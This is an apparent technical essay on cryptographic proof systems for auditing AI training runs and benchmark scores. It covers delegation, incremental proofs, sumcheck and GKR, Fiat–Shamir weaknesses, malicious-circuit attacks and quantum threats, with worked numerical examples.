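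Setup can also prepare the batch argument so that the reduction can extract a valid witness for step i. The check for this step then accepts a true weight as the input and a false one as the output. The update has only one correct output, so the developer must have found a collision in the Merkle tree or broken another component. If the chance of such a break is at most δ, then approximately

ε ≤ T · δ.

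A run of 10^25 steps has T ≈ 2^83. If δ is 2^−128, the developer's chance of success is at most about 2^−45. Lowering that bound to 2^−128 would require a δ of about 2^−211. The reduction loses only a factor of T because it guesses only a position in the run. It receives the developer's claim first, then computes the true weights and compares them with the claim. A reduction that had to guess a million-bit claim would lose a factor of 2^1,000,000.

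### The adaptive guarantee and the strength of LWE

Choudhuri and colleagues take their definition for deterministic programs from earlier work on delegation. It requires adaptive soundness for claims of the form "the fixed program M accepts the input x within T steps." Setup takes T and the length of x as inputs, and both are polynomial in λ. The developer may choose x after seeing the public keys for proving and verifying. For a training claim, x can contain the data, the seed and the claimed result, as well as the training code if M is a general interpreter.

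The 2021 scheme meets this definition under LWE, and ordinary hardness is enough when T is polynomial in λ. For a longer run, the loss of a factor T and the time the reduction spends on the training become significant. Paneth and Pass state their results for such runs under *T-hardness*, meaning that LWE must resist attackers of size polynomial in T.

The batch argument inside the scheme guarantees less than full knowledge soundness. Paneth and Pass point out that known limits apply to full knowledge soundness for batch arguments if the prover chooses the statements after seeing the keys. Under LWE, the reduction can extract a witness at one position that Setup chose in secret. This is enough for a public run, where the reduction can compare what it extracts with the true value.

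Choudhuri and colleagues also obtain delegation for P from a sub-exponential form of DDH. A quantum computer able to compute discrete logarithms would break that version.

### When the developer supplies the digest

A short proof helps an auditor less if they have to read the whole dataset for every claim. *Memory delegation* replaces the memory with its digest. In Choudhuri and colleagues' version, Setup outputs a digest key along with the proving and verification keys. Anyone can turn a configuration c into a λ-bit digest h in time proportional to the length of c times a polynomial in λ. The prover uses the full configurations c and c′ from before and after the run, while the verifier needs only the digests h and h′ and the proof.

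Soundness requires that no feasible prover can output c, c′, h, h′ and a proof such that

- the stated run really leads from c to c′,
- h is the digest of c, but h′ is not the digest of c′, and
- the verifier accepts.

This guarantee applies only if the prover outputs c in full. If a developer sends the auditor a random string as the digest of a nonexistent private dataset, the definition gives no guarantee about a proof the auditor accepts.

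Some earlier papers use a stronger definition, under which no feasible prover can produce accepted proofs for two different results h′ and h″ from the same starting digest h. This definition also covers digests of unknown origin, and it would stop a developer from proving one result to a regulator and a different one to a customer. But it still wouldn't show that h was computed from any actual data.

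The auditor therefore needs a digest from a party that had the data. It can compute one itself from a public dataset, or use one from an archive that it trusts. The proof is just as strong if the developer chose the data with bad intentions, as long as the digest is correct. One correct digest can be used to check every run on that dataset with the same digest key, without anyone rereading the data.

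### Extending the proof as training continues

Delegation produces a proof for a run with a known end. In *incrementally verifiable computation* (IVC), the prover can extend the proof after every step. Valiant introduced the idea in 2008 in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation*, to keep the prover's time and memory close to those of the computation itself.

An IVC claim has the form (c, c′, t), meaning that the machine goes from configuration c to c′ in t steps. The first claim is (c₀, c₀, 0), and its proof is empty. The update algorithm takes an accepted proof for the first i steps and produces one for the first i + 1. The proof's length must stay at poly(λ, log T), where T is the maximum number of steps. It must also be computationally infeasible for an attacker to find an accepted proof of a false claim with t ≤ T.

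Valiant's method merges a proof that the machine goes from c₁ to c₂ and a proof that it goes from c₂ to c₃ into one proof that it goes from c₁ to c₃. After 13 steps, the developer has one proof for steps 1–8, one for steps 9–12 and one for step 13. The proof for step 14 merges with the one for step 13, and at step 16 all the proofs merge into one. The developer never has to keep more than about log t proofs for a run of t steps.

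Merging must not make the proofs much longer. If each merged proof were as long as its two parts together, nothing would be gained. Paneth and Pass solve this with a *rate-1* batch argument, which proves k statements with witnesses of length m in a proof of length

m + O(m/λ) + poly(λ, log k).

The two old proofs are the witnesses for the new one. If λ is 128 and the O(m/λ) term is exactly m/128, then 84 levels of merging multiply the proof length by (1 + 1/128)^84, or about 1.9, not counting the fixed amount that each level adds.

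Valiant's security argument needed SNARKs whose extractor is barely larger than the prover, because it extracts proofs from within proofs at every level. According to Paneth and Pass, there is no known candidate SNARK with an explicit extractor of any size. Their scheme was the first full IVC from a falsifiable assumption. It needs ordinary LWE for polynomial T and T-hardness for larger T. An earlier scheme based on a falsifiable assumption had longer proofs, of length 2^O(√(log T · log λ)).

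IVC suits training because a training run proceeds by repeated updates, and developers often decide late how long to continue. An auditor can ask for the current state and its proof during the run. If a contractor cheats or goes bankrupt, another can continue from the last verified state. The update algorithm normally has to work for any accepted proof, even one made by a dishonest contractor, so the successor can extend any valid proof the first contractor leaves behind. A developer that later fine-tunes the model can also extend the original proof.

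Paneth and Pass's incremental scheme also reduces the memory needed for proving. Proving a computation with T steps and memory of size S takes T · poly(λ) time and S · poly(λ, log T) memory, though the polynomial factors may still be large. Kaizen, the neural-network system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, is also incremental, but it keeps the data and weights hidden.

Training data can also arrive during the run, for example from users. In *Verifiable Streaming Computation and Step-by-Step Zero-Knowledge*, Afshar and Goyal construct incremental proofs for programs whose input arrives piece by piece.

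### Auditors who read only part of the dataset

Without a trusted digest, an auditor might want to sample the dataset instead of reading all of it. *Succinct Non-interactive Arguments of Proximity* (Chen, Jin and Wichs, 2026) studies proofs for a verifier who reads only a small part of the statement.

Such a verifier cannot reject every false statement, because it reads only part of the statement and will usually miss a single changed bit. Soundness therefore covers only statements that are *ε-far* from every true one, meaning that at least a fraction ε of their bits would have to change to make them true.

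Chen and colleagues construct the first adaptively sound scheme of this kind for P, based on LWE or either of two other standard assumptions. For an n-bit statement, the proof length, the number of bits read and the verification time are each n^(1/2+o(1)) · poly(λ). If they also assume sub-exponentially secure iO, they get essentially the same figures for NP.

For the earlier 2 TB dataset of a trillion tokens, n is 1.6 × 10^13 bits and √n is 4 million bits, or 500 kB. Ignoring the factor poly(λ) and the small correction in the exponent, the auditor would read about 500 kB of the dataset and receive a proof of similar length.

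Chen and colleagues also prove that no scheme can do much better. In any adaptively sound scheme for P,

proof length × number of bits read = Ω(n).

Ignoring constant factors, an auditor given a 1,000-bit proof would have to read 1.6 × 10^10 bits of this dataset, or 2 GB. The bound is unconditional, so no new hardness assumption can get around it. Non-adaptive schemes can avoid it. Chen and colleagues use LWE and iO to construct a non-adaptive scheme for NP in which the proof length and the number of bits read are both fixed polynomials in λ. An auditor using this scheme would have to generate the CRS after the developer had fixed the dataset and the result.

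The proximity condition matters more for an audit than the number of bits. With ε = 1 percent, the guarantee allows the real training data to differ from the stated dataset by just under 20 GB. A developer could hide a benchmark's test questions in that much data many times over. Sampling could show that a model was trained on roughly the stated data, but it is unsuitable for proving that the developer left out a particular document.

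A score takes up only a few bits, so a statement with the right dataset and a false score is very close to a true one. One remedy is to encode the score with an error-correcting code so that it fills, say, a tenth of the statement, and changing the score changes a substantial fraction of the bits. An accepted proof would then mean that the score is correct for some dataset close to the stated one.

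### Hidden data and weights

If the data is private and the developer computes the digest itself, the developer's claim becomes "there is a dataset with this digest from which the stated run produces this model," with the dataset as the witness.

The reduction can no longer find the first bad step by comparing the entry at each position with the one true weight computed from public data. Many datasets share a digest and lead to different weights, so there is no single true weight. Reading one position at a time doesn't help either, since the record of each step could fit some dataset even if no single dataset fits all of them.

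Secrecy alone does not always have this effect. Afshar and Goyal also describe a version in which the verifier works with an encrypted digest, and neither the digest nor the proof reveals the data stream. This version could suit a data owner who computes the digest honestly and wants to check what a developer did with the data. It is less suited to a developer who controls both the data and the digest.

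Hidden weights cause the same difficulty when the claim doesn't determine them, even if the test set and the scoring code are public.

Chen and Jin's barrier also applies to incremental proofs (IVC). If LWE is sub-exponentially hard, a broad class of black-box reductions cannot prove IVC for NP secure under falsifiable assumptions when the CRS is much shorter than the witness.

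## Proofs made non-interactive by hashing

Most proof systems in use start from an interactive protocol in which the verifier asks random questions. The developer then computes those questions itself with a hash function, which reduces the exchange to a single message. This method handles hidden weights and data, and it needs neither obfuscation nor a new CRS for each claim. Its weak point is the hash function. Arnon and Yogev (2025) write in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that nearly all SNARK-based systems today assume that a real hash function is as safe here as an ideal one.

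### Kilian's protocol and Micali's proof

In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how to check any NP claim with very little communication, using only a collision-resistant hash function. The prover first rewrites its witness as a probabilistically checkable proof, a long encoding also used in delegation schemes. Random checks of a training run's equations can easily miss a single false one, but the encoding spreads any error widely enough for random checks to catch it. If at least half of all possible checks fail, for example, 128 random checks miss the error with probability at most 2^−128.

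The protocol has four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function.
2. The prover builds a Merkle tree over the encoding and sends the root.
3. The verifier picks random positions.
4. The prover opens the encoding at those positions.

The prover sends the root before seeing the questions, so it can't adapt the encoding to them. If the encoding has 2^90 entries and each of the 128 checks reads three of them, the last message contains 384 openings of 90 hashes each, or about 1.1 MB with SHA-256.

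Silvio Micali removed the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. In his version, the prover hashes the claim together with the root, and the result determines which positions the prover must open. Anyone can recompute this hash and check the openings, so the root and the openings make up the whole proof.

Writing out such an encoding takes the prover a lot of computation. Most current systems instead use more rounds of questions, which lets them use simpler encodings based on polynomials.

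### A sumcheck on four numbers

The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one value of a polynomial. For example, the claim might be that the squares of the four numbers in the earlier dataset, 1, 3, 2 and 4, add up to 30. A squared-error loss is also a sum of squares. All arithmetic is again modulo 97.

The prover places the numbers at the corners of a square, so that f(0, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = 3, f(1, 0) = 2 and f(1, 1) = 4. The polynomial f(a, b) = 1 + a + 2b takes these values at the corners and is also defined elsewhere, for example f(5, 7) = 20.

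1. The prover adds up the squares over b only and sends g₁(a) = f(a, 0)² + f(a, 1)² = 2a² + 8a + 10. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 10 + 20 = 30. It then picks a random number, here 5, and computes g₁(5) = 100 = 3.
2. The remaining claim is that f(5, 0)² + f(5, 1)² = 3. The prover sends g₂(b) = f(5, b)² = 4b² + 24b + 36. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 36 + 64 = 3, picks another random number, here 7, and computes g₂(7) = 400 = 12.
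3. The remaining claim is that f(5, 7)² = 12. The verifier needs only the value f(5, 7) = 20 to confirm it.

A prover that claims the sum is 31 can't send the true g₁, because its two values add up to 30. It has to send a different quadratic polynomial, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. Unless the verifier picks one of those points, the prover is left with a false claim about a shorter sum. The same happens in the second round, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 4 in 97.

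A table of 2^40 entries (about a trillion) takes 40 rounds. With a prime of about 2^128, the chance is at most 80 in 2^128. The prover's messages contain three numbers per round, or about 2 kB in total.

In step 3, the verifier needs a value of f but doesn't have the table, so the prover supplies the value using a *polynomial commitment*. The prover commits to f before the first round, then opens the commitment at (5, 7) with a short proof that f(5, 7) = 20. Some polynomial commitments are Merkle trees over many values of the polynomial. Others, such as the KZG scheme, use elliptic curves and a CRS whose creator has to delete a secret.

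### From one sum to a whole circuit

The GKR protocol, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008, applies sumcheck to an entire computation. The prover arranges the computation in layers, much as in a neural network, where each value depends on values in the layer before it. In a layer that multiplies matrices A and B, for instance, every output is a sum:

C(i, j) = Σₖ A(i, k) · B(k, j).

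The verifier starts from the claimed output and evaluates its polynomial at a random point. A sumcheck reduces this value to a claim about the preceding layer's polynomial, and further sumchecks repeat this layer by layer until the only claim left is about the inputs, which include the weights and the data. MIT's *Lecture 13* (2024) describes the protocol as a sequence of pairs of sumchecks. The prover proves the claim about the inputs by opening its polynomial commitment, without having to commit to the intermediate values.

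### Challenges from a hash

The verifier contributes only random numbers to these protocols. Such numbers are called *challenges*. In the Fiat–Shamir transformation, from 1986, the prover computes each challenge as a hash of everything so far:

- first challenge = H(statement, commitment, g₁)
- second challenge = H(statement, commitment, g₁, first challenge, g₂)

The auditor recomputes both hashes and checks the conversation as the verifier would have. In the formal definition in *Somewhere Statistical Soundness, Post-Quantum Security, and SNARGs* (Kalai, Vaikuntanathan and Zhang), the common reference string (CRS) consists of hash functions drawn at random from a family. Practical systems use a fixed hash function such as SHA-3.

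Each challenge depends on all earlier messages, so the prover has to produce its messages in order. According to *zkComposer* (2026), machine-learning proof systems commonly combine GKR with Fiat–Shamir, and the proof for one layer of a network can't start until the proofs for all preceding layers are complete.

Hashing the statement prevents the earlier matrix forgery, which worked because the prover knew the vector r = (1, t) before choosing its false matrix. With hashing, t must equal H(A, B, C). The first row of the false matrix C′ was off by (10, −1), so C′ passes only if 10 − t = 0. The old t satisfied this, but H(A, B, C′) might be 58, and 10 − 58 is not zero. The prover can design another matrix that passes for t = 58, but changing the matrix changes the hash input, so t would probably no longer be 58.

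### What a prover gains by trying many hashes

The *random oracle model* treats H as an enormous table of random values. Anyone can look up H of any input, but nobody can predict an entry without looking it up. In 1996, Pointcheval and Stern gave the first proof that Fiat–Shamir is sound in this model.

In the sumcheck, a challenge is lucky if it turns a false claim into a true one. At most two of the p possible challenges in each round are lucky, where p is the prime. A prover that starts from a false claim and ends with a true one must have received a lucky challenge in some round. Each lookup returns one new random challenge, so after Q lookups the prover has found a lucky one with probability at most about 2Q/p.

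This argument holds even if the prover does not choose its statement in advance. A new statement is a new input to H, and trying it takes one lookup. A developer may have 2^1,000,000 possible claims to choose from, but only the ones it tries add to its chance of proving a false one. This gives adaptive soundness without losing a factor of 2^n to guessing an n-bit claim. The Gentry–Wichs theorem does not apply, because modeling H as an ideal random table is not a falsifiable assumption.

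A prover whose machine computes a trillion hashes per second can make about 2^65 attempts in a year. With p near 2^128, each attempt succeeds with probability at most 2^−127, so the probability that any attempt succeeds that year is at most 2^−62. To keep that yearly probability below 2^−128, the designers would need a p of about 2^194.

With a 64-bit prime, one attempt to cheat may succeed with probability 2^−63. That would be safe in an interactive proof, but a year of hashing would produce about four successes. Systems that compute with small primes therefore build each challenge from several numbers. For example, four numbers modulo a 31-bit prime give about 124 bits.

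A prover can gain much more if cheating requires luck in several rounds. Suppose a verifier runs two checks in a row and a false claim passes each with probability 2^−64. In a live conversation, the claim passes both with probability 2^−128. With hashing, the prover tries about 2^64 versions of its first message until one produces a lucky challenge. It keeps that message and does the same for the second, so the forgery takes only about 2^65 hashes.

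Designers must therefore show that a protocol is *state-restoration* sound, meaning it withstands a prover who can return to any earlier point and ask for a new challenge. Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments* for a general class of systems that includes a version of the widely used Plonk with KZG commitments. Published analyses of many systems show only ordinary knowledge soundness. Külaots, Lipmaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Special Soundness and Binding Properties* that this leads to a high security loss under Fiat–Shamir, and they propose a stronger property that avoids this loss.

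The random oracle model also helps when the weights are hidden. In Micali's proof, a prover who can open positions under a Merkle root must have looked up the hashes that lead to it. An extractor with a list of these lookups can read the encoding from their inputs and recover the witness. A developer that publishes 256 random bits as its commitment has made no such lookups, so it can't open any positions.

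### Leaving the statement out of the hash

Some implementations hash the prover's messages but omit all or part of the statement. Cryptographers call this *weak Fiat–Shamir*. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source software and found 36 weak implementations, affecting 12 proof systems.

The sumcheck shows how serious the omission is. Suppose the software leaves out the commitment to the table, which is part of the statement. A dishonest prover can then go through the protocol before it has a table at all:

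1. It claims that the sum is 31 and sends 2a² + 9a + 10, which passes because 10 + 21 = 31. If the hash gives 5, the remaining claim is that the shorter sum equals 105 = 8.
2. It sends the constant polynomial 4, which passes because 4 + 4 = 8. If the hash gives 7, the remaining claim is that f(5, 7)² = 4.
3. It now needs a table with f(5, 7) = 2. The original table gives 20, so it subtracts 18 from every entry and commits to 80, 82, 81 and 83.

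The auditor accepts, although the squares of these four numbers add up to 93. If the hash had included the commitment, the new table would have changed both challenges.

Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov's *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild* (2024) collects real examples of this and other errors in the transformation, each of which lets a prover forge proofs. The fix is simple in principle, but a statement about a model has many parts. *VRMaaS* (2026) is a system for proving the scores of a reward model, which is a model that rates another model's answers. It hashes the description of every task, all commitments to weights and other arrays, and the identifiers of the request, the verifier and the configuration. For an evaluation claim, an auditor should check that the hash also covers the test set, the scoring rule and the claimed score.

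### Computations that contain the hash function

An implementation that hashes everything correctly can still fail if the prover designs the computation. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov proved that for every hash function there is a circuit for which GKR with Fiat–Shamir accepts a false statement.

The theorem assumes that the prover chooses the circuit and knows the hash function. It covers versions of GKR in which the prover commits to a hidden witness, as in machine-learning proofs. The circuit must be large enough to compute the commitment and the hash. It can then compute the verifier's first challenge and adjust its output so that the true and claimed outputs agree at the point where the verifier compares them.

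The random-oracle proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes the circuit has no access to the oracle. A real hash function is a short program, and a circuit can contain a copy of it. Cryptographers already knew of protocols that fail with every real hash function, but most of them had been designed to fail. GKR, however, was already used in real systems, including some that secure blockchains.

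The attack doesn't break the hash function or affect the interactive protocol. It also gives no way to forge a proof about a circuit that an honest party wrote, though nobody has proved that such a circuit is safe with a real hash function. Even *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), which uses a computer to check the central part of its soundness proof, makes no claim about the non-interactive version.

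In a stronger version of the result, Khovratovich and colleagues can take any circuit and any desired output and construct a second circuit that computes the same function but lets a prover produce an accepted proof of that output, even when it is false. An auditor who tests a developer's code on many inputs would therefore see nothing wrong.

Cryptographers disagreed about how much this matters. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, found the result exciting in theory but did not expect practical attacks, because the circuits are highly contrived. Matthew Green, in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), was more critical of the idealised models, saying they can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in reality. Schneier's point is reassuring when many independent parties have written and reviewed the circuit, but less so in an audit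 where the developer writes the circuit and profits from a false result.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, August 2026) extended the attack to systems in which the prover supplies a program and software turns it into a list of equations. If this conversion is expressive enough, whoever writes the program can prove false statements. The attack works on variants of the proof systems Spartan and Aurora, so avoiding GKR does not prevent it. In the vulnerable systems, the first challenge depends on the program but not on the equations generated from it. Fenzi proves that hashing the generated equations instead makes the system as sound as the underlying protocol is when the equations don't come from a program. This fix doesn't help if the underlying protocol is vulnerable, as GKR is.

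Arnon and Yogev propose a more general fix. The prover hashes the conversation to get a puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the conversation and the solution together to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the circuit can perform, so the circuit can't compute the challenge. The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly.

Given the puzzle z, the prover builds a Merkle tree over the long list (z, 1), (z, 2), (z, 3) and so on. A hash of the root selects a random set of entries, which the prover then opens. A prover who has built only half of the tree will almost certainly fail to open them all. A Bitcoin-style puzzle would be unsuitable because a circuit could guess a solution with small but relevant probability.

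Arnon and Yogev prove that the repair works for three-message protocols, in a model where the circuit can also look up values of the random oracle. GKR has many more messages, so the proof doesn't cover it, and they offer only evidence that the repair works there. The repair also requires more computation for larger claims. If a single circuit covered a training run of 10^25 operations, the puzzle would take more than 10^25 steps.

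### Hash functions with a security proof

Another approach is to find a real hash function for which Fiat–Shamir is provably sound. This works for some protocols that are proofs in the strict sense. In these protocols, each false claim and first message determine a small set of challenges that would let a cheating prover succeed, and researchers can use learning with errors to build hash functions that avoid such a set. According to Kalai and colleagues, this approach covers the original GKR protocol.

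It does not cover Kilian's protocol or GKR with a hidden witness. Both use a short commitment that in principle opens to many strings, so the commitment alone doesn't determine which challenges would let a false proof pass. In 2019, James Bartusek and colleagues built a contrived but collision-resistant hash function for the Merkle tree that makes Micali's proof unsound, no matter which function supplies the challenges. A security proof for Micali's construction therefore needs a commitment with some structure beyond collision resistance.

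Kalai and colleagues suggested a commitment that completely fixes the entries at a few secret positions, similar to the one in the delegation scheme for P. They conjectured that Fiat–Shamir is sound for the resulting protocol, but their version covers only P and parts of NP.

*Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) covers all of NP. Its commitment fixes a short digest of the encoding, called the *shadow*. The shadow determines whether the verifier would accept on any given challenge, so it can be pictured as a list of the possible challenges, each marked "pass" or "fail". For a false claim, only a small fraction can be marked "pass". Since the commitment fixes the list, it also fixes which challenges a false claim would pass, and a hash function based on LWE can avoid them.

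The scheme so far shows only feasibility. It assumes LWE and a commitment of this new kind, which Guan and Yogev can build only from strong assumptions. It shows that no attack can break Micali's construction for every choice of components. But its soundness is only non-adaptive, whereas Micali's original proof is adaptively sound if the hash function is ideal.

### Code and architecture supplied by the developer

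With a real hash function, an auditor has to limit the developer's control over the computation. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 suggest this division:

| Part of the claim | Who should fix it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof system, hash function and the software that turns code into equations | The auditor or a public standard | The developer could otherwise pick a weak combination |
| Training code, scoring code and architecture | The auditor, or the developer from a short menu | Both attacks need a computation that the prover designed |
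| Digest of the generated equations | The auditor computes it, and the first hash includes it | Hashing only the program allows Fenzi's attack |
| Weights, data and salts | The developer | They are the hidden input and leave the equations unchanged |

Developers will want to use their own training code. The auditor should then read the source and generate the equations itself, since tests can't expose a malicious circuit. A whole training run would require far too many equations to generate, but a system that proves one update at a time can reuse the same list for every update.

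Looking for hash functions in the code isn't a sufficient test, because an honest training proof also computes hashes when it recomputes the Merkle root of the dataset. Many systems also join their proofs by *recursion*, in which a circuit checks the previous proof and so has to compute the Fiat–Shamir hash. Arnon and Yogev consider it impractical to ban circuits that can compute the hash, since designers make hash functions simple and proof systems powerful. They also doubt that a ban would make the system secure.

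The auditor could instead draw a random key for the hash function after the developer submits its code. This gives limited protection, because the code can later read the key from its hidden input. Khovratovich and colleagues describe attacks in which the circuit doesn't depend on the hash function, though these need a very deep circuit or further assumptions.

The problem can return with a private architecture. If the developer sends only a digest of its circuit, outsiders cannot tell whether the digest came from an honest network or a malicious circuit. A confidential review would help, but the public would then have to trust the reviewer.

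The auditor could also publish a fixed circuit that takes the architecture as part of its hidden input. If this circuit can run any program, the developer can hide a malicious program in the architecture, so fixing the circuit gives little protection. It is safer for the circuit to accept only a few settings, such as the number of layers, their width and a choice among standard operations. The developer can keep these settings secret while the proof confirms that they are allowed.

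Even with a fixed architecture, the developer chooses the weights, which can act as a program. For two bits a and b, a unit that outputs max(0, a + b − 1) computes their logical AND, and a large enough network of such units can compute a hash function. To repeat the 2025 attack this way, the network would also have to compute the commitment to its own weights. The published theorems neither show that an ordinary architecture allows this nor rule it out.

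## Security against quantum provers

A developer with a large quantum computer could break the mathematics behind many proof systems in use, and so deceive an auditor even if the circuit and the hash function are fixed. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, computes discrete logarithms and factors large numbers in polynomial time on such a machine. Nobody has built one that large, but commitments and proofs can stay in use for decades.

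An auditor and a developer have three separate things to worry about:

- **Forging:** a developer with a quantum computer proves a false claim.
- **Reopening:** the developer opens an old commitment to different weights.
- **Leaking:** someone who stored a proof years ago uses a quantum computer to learn the hidden weights from it.

| Scheme based on | Forging | Reopening | Leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
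| Discrete logarithms | Yes | Yes | No if hiding and zero-knowledge are unconditional, yes if the scheme encrypts the weights |
| Pairings (such as KZG) | Yes | Yes | No with added randomness, but plain KZG reveals one equation about the weights |
| Hash functions | No known attack | No known attack | No known attack if the salts are long |
| Lattices | No practical attack | No practical attack | Some designs hide unconditionally, others rely on LWE |

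### Broken binding, intact hiding

A *Pedersen commitment* to a weight w with salt r is g^w · h^r, where g and h are public. With g = 2, h = 13 and arithmetic modulo 23, a developer who commits to w = 3 with salt r = 5 publishes 2^3 · 13^5 = 9. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 exponents, so w and r are whole numbers from 0 to 10.

A quantum computer finds that 13 = 2^7 modulo 23, so the commitment is 2^(w + 7r). To open it to w = 8 instead, the developer solves 8 + 7r = 5 modulo 11 and gets r = 9. The new opening passes because 2^8 · 13^9 = 3 · 3 = 9 modulo 23.

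But the commitment doesn't reveal the original weight. Each weight from 0 to 10 has exactly one salt that leads to 9, so all 11 are equally possible. This hiding is *unconditional*, meaning that no amount of computing power defeats it. Zero-knowledge can be unconditional too, if simulated proofs have practically the same distribution as real ones. A stored proof of that kind keeps the private data hidden even after its soundness fails.

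An encryption of the weights is instead unconditionally binding, but a quantum computer could decrypt it if the encryption relies on discrete logarithms. No commitment can be both unconditionally binding and unconditionally hiding, because if only one set of weights fits the commitment, an attacker with unlimited time can find it.

KZG commitments use *pairings*, operations on elliptic-curve points that let a verifier check a multiplication of hidden numbers. The CRS contains encoded powers of a secret τ. A developer with a quantum computer can recover τ and then has the same abilities as someone who ran Setup and kept the secret.

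Suppose the committed polynomial is f(X) = 1 + 2X, τ is 4, and the hidden numbers are modulo 11. The commitment then encodes f(4) = 9. To prove that f(6) = y, the developer must supply a number q with

q · (4 − 6) = 9 − y.

The true value is y = 2, which gives q = 2. A developer who knows τ can also claim y = 5 and supply q = 9, because 9 · (−2) = −18 = 4 = 9 − 5.

The known quantum attacks on hash functions only speed up searching. Grover's algorithm takes about the square root of the number of steps a classical search takes, so finding a 256-bit salt for a guessed set of weights would take about 2^128 steps.

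### Changing the model after seeing the test

The order of an audit requires the developer to commit to the weights before the auditor picks the test set. If the commitment depends on discrete logarithms, a developer with a quantum computer can get round this:

1. The developer publishes a Pedersen commitment to the weights of an ordinary model.
2. The auditor chooses 100 new questions and sends them.
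3. The developer trains a second model of the same architecture on these questions until it answers all of them correctly.
4. The developer computes a salt with which the old commitment opens to the second model's weights.
5. The developer proves that the committed model scores 100 percent.

A commitment to a whole network is the product g₁^w₁ · g₂^w₂ · … · h^r, with one power for each weight and one for r, but the developer still has to solve only one equation for r.

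The statement proved in step 5 is true, since the second model has this score and its weights open the commitment. A quantum-safe proof system would therefore accept the proof, and its extractor would recover the second model's weights. So binding has to be quantum-safe even if the proof system already is. Quantum-safe binding is also needed to keep a proof about training and a proof about a score tied to the same model.

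Future quantum computers threaten commitments that a developer reuses for later audits, as Liang and colleagues' protocol allows, but they can't change an audit that has already ended. Before such computers exist, the developer could publish a hash-based commitment and prove that it is to the same weights as the original. Old proofs will keep their value only if a reliable timestamp shows that they date from before anyone could forge them.

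### Rewinding a prover

A scheme built from quantum-safe components can still lack a proof of quantum security. Many security proofs rely on *rewinding* the prover, which means saving its state, asking it a question, then restoring the state and asking another.

The classical security proof for Kilian's protocol, the four-message scheme that uses a Merkle tree, relies on rewinding. The reduction runs a cheating prover until it has sent the Merkle root. It then queries random positions of the encoding, records the answers, rewinds the prover and queries others. Once it has collected enough positions, it has either an encoding that would convince the verifier or two different openings of the same position, which give a collision in the hash function.

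The no-cloning theorem rules out copying a quantum prover's state, and reading an answer from that state can change it irreversibly. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that if a prover answers a random question correctly with probability ε, earlier techniques were guaranteed to recover k correct answers only with probability about ε^(2k−1). With ε = ½, that is 1 in 32 for three answers and 1 in 2^199 for a hundred. Kilian's protocol needs far more than a hundred answers.

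Asking a quantum prover more questions doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers. In one example from Chiesa and colleagues, the expected number of correct answers never exceeds 1/(2 − 2ε), however many questions the reduction asks. For a success rate ε of 10 percent, this limit is about 0.56. An ordinary prover with the same success rate would answer about 100 of 1,000 questions correctly.

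One part of the solution is to require the hash function to be *collapsing*, which is a stronger property than collision resistance. A quantum prover can hold many possible answers at once, in superposition. With a collapsing hash function, the prover can't detect whether someone has measured which of the accepted answers it holds, so the reduction can record an answer without noticeably disturbing the prover's state.

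Checking whether the prover succeeds still disturbs its state. After each question, a repair procedure therefore brings the state's chance of success back to roughly its earlier level, without needing to restore the original state exactly.

Chiesa and colleagues used this method to prove that Kilian's protocol is secure against quantum provers for all of NP if LWE is hard for quantum computers. Their proof covers knowledge soundness and gave the first quantum-safe succinct argument based on a falsifiable assumption.

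Practical systems use more rounds than Kilian's protocol. *Quantum Rewinding for Many-Round Protocols* (Lai, Malavolta and Spooner) shows how to rewind across many rounds in protocols that repeatedly fold a long list in half, as Bulletproofs does. *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2025) covers a general class of protocols in which the prover commits to a new encoding in each round. Writing down such a prover's strategy as a classical string could take exponential effort, so the paper's reduction extracts a quantum algorithm instead.

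These results are about interactive protocols, in which the auditor asks the questions live.

### Arguments that need no rewinding

The simplest way to deal with rewinding is to avoid it, as Kalai and colleagues do with *somewhere statistically sound* arguments. In their version of Kilian's protocol, the verifier's hash key secretly fixes the encoding at a few positions. If the verifier later asks about exactly those positions, a prover with a false claim almost certainly fails, even with unlimited computing power for its last message.

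The reduction receives a hash key and a set of positions, and must decide whether the positions are the fixed ones or random. It runs the cheating prover once, asks for these positions, and guesses "random" if the prover passes. A prover that often passes with random positions would therefore reveal information that the key is supposed to hide. With the right hash function, this would contradict the hardness of LWE.

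The same argument works for a quantum prover because the prover runs only once. The method covers P and NP claims that a machine can check with little memory, because communication grows with the memory needed. For a claim about hidden weights, that memory could be very large.

The LWE-based delegation schemes for public training runs also have security reductions that run the prover only once, so these schemes are adaptively sound against quantum provers too if LWE is hard for quantum computers.

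### Hashing in superposition

Fiat–Shamir removes the live questions, but a developer with a quantum computer can evaluate the hash function on many inputs in superposition. The *quantum random oracle model* therefore lets the prover query an ideal hash function in superposition. The classical extractor reads the list of the prover's queries, but no such list exists in the quantum model, and recording the queries naively would disturb the prover.

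In 2019, Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner proved that Micali's construction is secure in this model, as is the *BCS transformation*, which extends Micali's idea to protocols with several rounds. According to *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, the result for the BCS transformation requires *round-by-round soundness*, which roughly means that a false claim must remain false after each round except with a tiny probability. The sumcheck has this property because lucky challenges are rare in every round.

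Grover's algorithm makes those lucky challenges easier to find. With a prime of about 2^128, an ordinary computer needs about 2^127 attempts at a round and a quantum computer about 2^64. One quantum computer evaluating a billion hashes per second would still need several hundred years, and a hundred such machines would only be about ten times faster. Larger challenges give more protection.

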